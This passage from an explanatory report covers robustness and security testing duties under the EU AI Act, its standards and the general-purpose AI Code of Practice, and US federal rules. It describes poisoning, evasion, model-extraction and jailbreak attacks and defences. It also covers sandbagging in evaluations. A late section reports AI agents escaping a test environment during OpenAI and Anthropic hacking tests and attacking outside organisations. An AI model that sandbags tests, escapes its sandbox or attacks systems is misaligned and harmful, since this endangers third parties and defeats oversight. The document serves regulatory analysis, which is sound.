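Under Recital 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the AI Act's assessment procedure also covers the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements. But if the Cyber Resilience Act classes a product as "important" or "critical" and the AI Act would let its provider use internal control, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures apply to cybersecurity instead. An outside body might then assess how well the system resists attack, while the provider alone assesses how well it handles noise and faults.

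### Duties after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check whether it still meets the requirements. For the X-ray software, the provider could compare a sample of results with the radiologists' final diagnoses each month, separately for each type of scanner. The monitoring plan must be part of the technical documentation. In 2026, the Commission lost its power to impose a binding template for this plan, but it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

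Much of the data will have to come from deployers. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals and employers, to monitor the system according to the instructions for use and to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the authority and the provider or distributor.

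Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so retraining it quickly could break the law. Makers of medical devices report most incidents under device law and use the AI Act's procedure only for breaches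 of fundamental rights.

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in advance in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A provider that expects its X-ray software to learn from each new scanner's images can therefore specify in advance what data it will use, how it will test the result and which scores it will accept. If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell that body about any intended change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate.

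A hospital that substantially modifies the software becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must give the new one enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and offer technical access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

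### Authorities and fines

Market surveillance authorities can require full access to a provider's documentation and data sets. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. When a system poses a risk and breaks the Act, they can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If a provider assessed its own system, the authority may be the first outsider to examine the robustness tests.

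National authorities do most of the checking, but the 2026 amendment made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for certain systems. These include systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, with exceptions such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. A developer that turns its own language model into a hiring tool will therefore answer to the AI Office. The Office can inspect premises in the EU, order access to the system and appoint outside auditors. It can also arrange any third-party assessment the system needs before sale, using a notified body that acts on the Commission's behalf.

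A provider whose high-risk system does not meet the robustness requirement faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks a fine of up to €600,000. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps. Giving incorrect or misleading information to an authority or notified body carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This could apply to a company that altered its test reports, even if its system was sound.

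## Which EU standards say how to test, and when do the duties start?

Providers of high-risk systems still have no official European standard for testing robustness. By late October 2026, the European Commission had cited only one standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal, and it covers quality management. A draft on cybersecurity has gone out for comment, and work on a separate robustness standard has only just begun. These gaps are one reason the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028 instead of August 2026 and August 2027.

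### The request and the missed deadlines

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, brings together experts from industry, civil society and universities. The request lists ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not take part in the drafting.

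The committee missed its first deadline, April 2025. The Act did not have a final text until 2024, so the committee spent the first year working on standards for a law that could still change. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

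In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes:

- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then comment on them.
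- If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and others comment, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows.

When the vote is skipped, the committee deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. So if a hospital association finds a serious gap in a test during the enquiry, the first version may still be published with that gap.

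### What exists so far

The letters "pr" mark a draft. These are the European projects that matter most for robustness:

| Standard | Subject | Related part of the AI Act | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Measuring the accuracy of computer vision | Article 15(1) and (3) | In development |
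| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Draft of May 2026 sent to public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Article 15(4) | Project begun in August 2026, no draft listed |

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives 14 October as the date it takes legal effect. The standard changes little for robustness, although the two bodies announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". Article 17 of the AI Act requires a provider to have written procedures for testing, and a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet that requirement. The presumption does not extend to how well the system itself performs, such as whether X-ray software copes with blurred images, because the standard does not cover this.

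Companies cannot use a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, in place of the Act's quality management system. The Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions too different.

The committee first planned to cover robustness and accuracy together in part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. By July 2026, part 2 was about transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. Robustness became a separate project, part 5, on 4 August. DIN, the German standards institute, lists no draft in its entry for the project, *AI trustworthiness framework*.

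The renumbering can mislead buyers. A second DIN project page, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, offers a draft of part 2 dated January 2027. The draft is listed under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency, so anyone who orders it for advice on robustness testing will probably get the wrong document.

### What the cybersecurity draft contains

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is the most detailed European text so far on how to test an AI system against attack. The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the draft's scope, definitions and structure. Under the draft, a provider first describes the circumstances in which its system operates. It then identifies the system's vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the risks that matter. Finally, it chooses measures, tests them and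 documents the results.

The chapter on measures deals in turn with data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each of them it has separate clauses for the five tasks in Article 15(5). In the case of data poisoning, the maker of the X-ray software might meet them as follows:

- **Prevent:** accept training images only from hospitals it has vetted.
- **Detect:** search new images for suspicious patterns, such as the same white square in one corner.
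- **Respond:** stop retraining when it finds such a pattern.
- **Resolve:** remove the poisoned images and retrain the model from a clean copy.
- **Control:** cap the share of training data that any one hospital can supply, so that a missed attack does limited damage.

The draft defines "control", the least obvious of the five terms in the Act, as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time.

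The draft goes further than Article 15(5) in some respects. It has a clause on threats to generative AI and defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which the Act mentions. Its scope also includes organisational solutions, whereas Article 15(5) refers only to technical ones. However, the recommended organisational controls are in an informative annex, so a provider can comply with the standard without following them.

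The next chapter, on testing, covers when in a system's life the provider must test, and then tests for poisoning, evasion, leaks of confidential information and exploitation of the model or algorithm. For adversarial testing, the provider identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and addresses how much the attacker is assumed to know. The result can depend on this assumption, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can find weaknesses that others would miss.

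The chapter also has a clause on "composite and red-team testing". Attackers combine methods. For example, one might send a system thousands of queries, build an imitation of the model from the answers, and then use it to find altered images that will fool the original. Separate tests for confidentiality and evasion could miss this kind of attack.

The last testing clause covers acceptance criteria. According to the table of contents, it takes up less than a page, which is too short to set limits for every kind of high-risk system. Providers will probably have to choose and justify their own. The draft's scope includes providing "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, but these need not be numerical.

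If a technique is not reasonably attainable for their type of system, providers can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible because defences for some kinds of AI are immature, but a careless provider could also use the exception to skip techniques that are attainable, so auditors should read those justifications first.

The draft does not cover conventional security, such as passwords and network protection. It carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice.

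### What the international standards offer

The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closest to a manual for testing robustness. It covers neural networks, the type of model behind most image and language software. Part 1, a technical report, gives an overview of methods and performance measures. Part 2 covers formal methods, and part 3 covers statistical methods.

A formal method proves that a model's answer stays the same for every input within a stated range. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, the claim to prove is

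$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This means the answer doesn't change as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A proof covers all the possible images at once, while there are far too many to test one by one. If just 100 pixels can each stay the same or get one shade lighter or darker, there are $3^{100}$ possible images, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

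A statistical method tests the model on a sample of disturbed inputs to estimate how often it fails. If the X-ray software gets 40 of 1,000 blurred images wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points.

Formal methods are most useful against attacks, and statistical methods against accidents. A proof about small pixel changes does not cover a new scanner that alters the whole image, and proofs take a great deal of computation for large models. The hospital could answer its question by testing a sample of images from the new scanner. But that sample could easily miss a failure that occurs once in a million images, and an attacker will look for that failure.

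ISO/IEC 24029 applies only to neural networks, so a lender that scores applicants with decision trees needs other methods. Tamponi and colleagues describe part 1 as highly generic and doubt that the tests and metrics expected in part 3 will be detailed enough for every setting. The European Parliament's research service counts only EN 18286 as harmonised under the AI Act, although Tamponi and colleagues at one point call part 1 a harmonised standard too. Following the series may produce good evidence under the Act, but it does not shift the burden of proof to the authorities.

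ISO and IEC are also developing a series on testing AI in general, ISO/IEC 42119.

### Why the duties start later than planned

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. In November 2025, with the standards still missing, the Commission proposed changing these dates. The duties for Annex III systems would have started a transition period after standards or common specifications became available, and no later than 2 December 2027, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the trade association for leasing companies.

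Parliament and the Council replaced that mechanism with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the Annex I duties begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed the new Annex III date as the latest possible start, so fixing it gave companies certainty but removed the public's chance of an earlier start.

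The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the delay. Without standards, common specifications or guidance, and with many national authorities not yet in place, lawmakers expected compliance to cost far more and the rules to work badly. A provider would have had to guess what "as resilient as possible" means, and might have had to repeat its tests once a standard appeared. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* similarly says that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

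One argument against the delay is that Article 15 has been public since 2024 and standards are optional, so complying without them is harder but possible. The delay also makes people whose job or credit applications go through these systems wait 16 months longer for protection.

The delay also increases the number of systems that are exempt from the rules. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. For example, a company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

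This exemption is a particular problem for robustness because it gives providers a reason to leave a model unchanged, and a model that stays the same while the labour market changes may well fail. In practice, many systems will come under the rules anyway, because software needs updating and a significant change to the design ends the exemption.

The delay may not leave enough time to finish the robustness standard. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public enquiry, in late 2025, to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard could be ready by mid-2027. The robustness standard has no listed draft, and it would have to enter its enquiry around December 2026 to be ready for the Annex III date. Providers of hiring and credit software should plan to prove robustness without a harmonised standard. Makers of medical devices have a better chance of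 getting one in time.

### Can one standard cover every sector?

Even a finished robustness standard might leave the main questions open. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard cannot settle which tests a system needs, because three things determine the answer:

- **The use:** a self-driving car must withstand attacks, which may matter little for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus.
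- **The data:** images suffer from noise, blur and bad weather, while text suffers from typing errors, substituted words and changes of style.
- **The model:** batch normalisation, a common training technique, can raise accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

A general standard that made every test compulsory would waste some providers' time, but if no tests were compulsory, providers could choose the ones their systems are likely to pass. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose layers of standards. General standards would define terms and principles, and sector standards would identify the risks in each field and guide the choice of methods. For medical scans, a sector standard might require tests across scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses. Because printed standards go out of date quickly, a shared online collection of methods and benchmarks, which providers could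 add to, would supplement them.

There are also good reasons to keep the standards general. The committee has missed two deadlines with ten general topics, and writing a separate robustness standard for each sector would multiply the work. A company that sells the same ranking software to employers and universities would also have to follow two standards that might conflict. A general standard can still be demanding without listing tests. The cybersecurity draft requires the provider to assess its own circumstances and threats before choosing measures, and an auditor can check whether it did so properly.

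This procedural approach answers part of the objection, because it can force the maker of the X-ray software to explain why it tested three scanners and not ten. But whether two extra missed cases of tuberculosis per hundred are acceptable is a medical judgement, which a procedure can't settle. Tamponi and colleagues are therefore right that somebody with knowledge of the sector has to decide the pass marks. If no standard sets them, the provider decides, and later perhaps a court.

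The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for sector standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws, such as the ones on toys and medical devices. These will build on the general standards already cited in the Official Journal, so they cannot cover robustness until the general robustness standard is finished. They will also apply only to regulated products, so the new duty does not require a sector standard on hiring, credit or education.

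### Who gets to see the drafting

It matters who writes a standard, because the writers decide whether it includes a pass mark. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence on EU policy, complained that private bodies were writing these rules without enough openness. The complaint led to an inquiry by Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* set out the complaint to the Commission.

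The public cannot see the agendas and minutes of JTC 21 and its working groups, or a list of the committee's members. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* called these "significant issues", because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. It did not decide whether this also applies to documents from the drafting process.

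The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to use its available means to make those bodies more open, and published this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

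The Commission can decline the request because the Ombudsman cannot issue binding orders. The request comes early enough to affect the work on robustness, where drafting has hardly begun. Published minutes would show who argued for and against a strict test, and whether the small drafting group from October 2025 made choices that the wider committee had too little time to question.

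## What must makers of general-purpose models test in the EU?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Makers of the most capable ones must test them against attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Unlike the postponed duties for high-risk systems, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

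The tests also have a different purpose. Makers of large language models mainly have to find out whether a model could cause serious harm, by itself or through misuse, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to break them. Their tests therefore mostly concern adversarial robustness, whereas makers of hiring software have to show that it keeps ranking applicants properly when something goes wrong.

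### Which models fall under the rules

The testing duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

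Developers often estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold.

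A provider that discovers its model has reached the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2025). The provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. This option is sensible because the amount of computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

Some open-source models are exempt from part of the rules, but Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Makers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

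### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in the words of RGPD's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
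- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The article does not specify which attacks to try, how often a safeguard may fail or who should do the testing. Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting. The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers testing and applies only to models with systemic risk.

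### From a list of risks to a decision

A company that signs the Code must examine four risks for every such model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The maker must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. The Code lists ordinary unreliability only as one possible source of such risks, so a chatbot that gives worse answers to misspelt questions is not a concern in itself.

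The company then writes scenarios of how each harm might come about, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with tiers it defined in advance. Each tier must be measurable and describe a level of capability, such as the ability to break into a well-protected network without human help. Each of the four risks must have at least one tier that the model has not reached.

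The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for test errors and for safeguards that people might bypass. As with the thresholds in Article 9, the company sets the tiers and the margin itself. It must justify them in a written framework and show the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The company must complete this full process at least once before putting the model on the market. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen beforehand, such as each time training passes a certain amount of computation.

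### What counts as a good test

The Code has three quality criteria for the full evaluations. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test setting, which requires large enough samples, repeated runs and questions that were not in the training data. It has external validity if the result also predicts what the model will do outside the test. It is reproducible if others get consistent results using the same data and code.

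A careless test of a dangerous capability usually makes a model look safer than it is. For example, testing a model's hacking skills in a simple chat window would miss much of what it can do when customers let it run commands on a computer for hours. The Code therefore requires testers to draw out the model's full abilities. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and must give it the tools that customers are expected to give it. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during a test.

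The testers also need adequate access to the model. This can include its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, since testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length for most evaluations, so a shorter test does not automatically break the Code.

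### When outsiders have to test the model

Signatories must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. Unlike a notified body, an evaluator needs no designation from a member state and issues no certificate. The company chooses the evaluator and can release the model despite a critical report, but it must explain to the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's findings influenced its decision.

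There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model" on the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, except for minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also introduce no materially different risk scenarios and have no known feature that would make it materially more dangerous. A smaller version of an existing model might qualify, but a company's most capable new model probably would not.

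A reference model must normally have gone through the full process, but a model that was on the market before the Code was published can also be used if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model could therefore avoid external testing by being compared with an older one that no outsider tested.

The second exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A company could abuse this exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept, so the AI Office should ask what terms it offered.

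After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model, unless the model meets the reference test. It must not take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Safeguards that hold under attack

The Code's clearest robustness requirement is that safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering what it writes, must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to remove its refusals. Testers have to check whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

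Whether a model's safeguards are sufficient depends partly on how the company releases it. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can filter requests and close the accounts of people who keep trying to break the rules. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the filters and retrain it in private. Refusal training that is enough for a hosted model may therefore be far too weak for a downloadable one.

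The Code gives no maximum failure rate, and a low average rate can be misleading. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of jailbreak attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Real attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their chances. A useful test report would therefore give the number of attempts, the share that failed, the attackers' skill and the time they had.

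Theft needs separate defences, because a thief who copies the parameters can remove the safeguards. The Code requires security that can withstand outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Companies must also protect against insiders, which under the Code include AI models. One listed measure is a sandbox, which isolates a model from other computers. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same purpose.

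### The Model Report

The company sends its evidence to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, which must include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with an explanation of how the testers ran and scored them
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
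- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from external evaluators, or the reason why there were none

Random samples make it harder for model makers to show only flattering examples, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. Five samples are enough to reveal a badly designed test, but far too few to check a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company may send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The Office does not have to approve the report before launch. The company must update the report when something undermines its justification, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

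Serious incidents need separate reports. The deadlines match those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to robustness. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

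Meta still has to comply with Article 55, because only the Code is voluntary. The second paragraph of *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The simplest way is probably to explain point by point how the company achieves the same result as the Code.

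Signing the Code does not prove compliance either. Only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, and Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory mainly gains a clearer idea of what the AI Office expects.

### What the Commission can do

Until August 2026, the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. It can now demand information and documents. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model itself if it lacks sufficient information or is investigating a systemic risk. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model and appoint independent experts. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

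A company may also face enforcement action for ignoring a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). An auditor of the company's files therefore has reason to check the figures in the Model Report against the underlying test logs, since a mismatch could lead to enforcement even if the model is safe.

The Office's capacity is limited. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Office's first move was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

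### The July 2026 break-in and the planned investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

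The incidents exposed a tension in the Code's requirements. A realistic test of hacking skills gives the model powerful tools and few safeguards, which makes an escape more dangerous and a secure sandbox more important.

The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for more information in the autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

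On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not found that either company broke the Act.

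### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before then, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. If the exemption covers the July test, Article 55 may not have applied to it.

OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research model it never released, which gives it a serious argument that the duties in Article 55 did not apply. Those duties begin once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The law firm Weil also concludes that the Act generally does not cover models a company uses only internally.

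But Weil notes two conditions in Recital 97. The internal model must not be essential for providing a product or service, and it must not affect the rights of individuals. A research model might fail the first if it helps build or monitor a company's commercial products, and the second if a break-in exposes personal data. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies not to assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. However, because the conditions appear only in a recital, a court could give them less weight than the articles.

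The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and that the duties apply from then on. The wording of Article 55 also gives this view some support, since it covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Applying the duties this early makes sense for a model that later goes on sale, because a company could otherwise ignore every risk until launch, but it is harder to do for a model that never goes on sale.

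The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market in July, the exemption for work before release would not cover further tests of it. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI's risk assessment or security was inadequate for that model, which apparently had the smaller role.

The timing of the break-in could limit any fine, because it took place before 2 August 2026, when the power to impose fines took effect. The duties already applied, but EU law generally bars retroactive penalties. The Commission may therefore need to identify a failure that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that the company did not correct.

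The same uncertainty affects incident reports. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki. No one has shown that the hijacking caused measurable harm, and The Next Web points out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting model misbehavior that causes none.

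## What do US federal rules ask of agencies, device makers and banks?

US federal duties to test AI for robustness depend on who uses a system and for what. Federal agencies must test certain AI before they use it, but they check their own work. Makers of medical devices must usually show their test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device. Banks test their own models under guidance that their supervisors rewrote in April 2026. The new version is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

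### NIST's framework and its taxonomy of attacks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, supplies much of the vocabulary. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST recommends carrying them out throughout a system's life. Under "measure", an organisation chooses methods and metrics, starting with its most significant risks, and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure, according to NIST's *Measure*, part of an online companion to the framework. Robustness comes up mainly under these headings:

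- **Validity and reliability:** the organisation demonstrates that the system works as intended and documents how far the results may fail to carry over to new conditions.
- **Safety:** the system can fail safely, particularly outside the conditions for which its makers built it.
- **Security and resilience:** the organisation evaluates how well the system withstands attacks and unexpected events.

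The maker of the X-ray software might report the software's miss rate on each scanner in the test, program it to pass images from unknown scanners to a radiologist, and test it with images altered to cause errors. The framework sets no pass mark and lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two makers could follow it equally well and accept very different miss rates. The framework recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or experts who did not build the system, but those experts may work for the same company.

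The taxonomy of attacks that Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025 gives more detail on security and also covers defences. A developer can defend against evasion by training the model on altered images with the correct labels, which researchers call adversarial training. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have broken many published defences, so a tester should attack the defended model again rather than rely on the defence's reputation.

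Both documents are voluntary. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025. It is also revising the framework, so a contract that cites it should name the version.

### When federal agencies have to test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, requires some testing inside government. The rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum dated 3 April and known as M-25-21. It replaced a similar memorandum from the Biden administration.

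The main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be on people's rights or safety, on their access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services, or on critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A system can still be high-impact even if a person reviews each decision.

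The memorandum lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for a decision. They include medical diagnosis, crime forecasts, decisions on loans and benefits, and hiring for federal jobs. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong for a system must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The rules do not cover AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the duties for high-impact AI.

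For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment and update it periodically
- monitor the AI's performance and security, and look for harm to people's rights
- train and oversee the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
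- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

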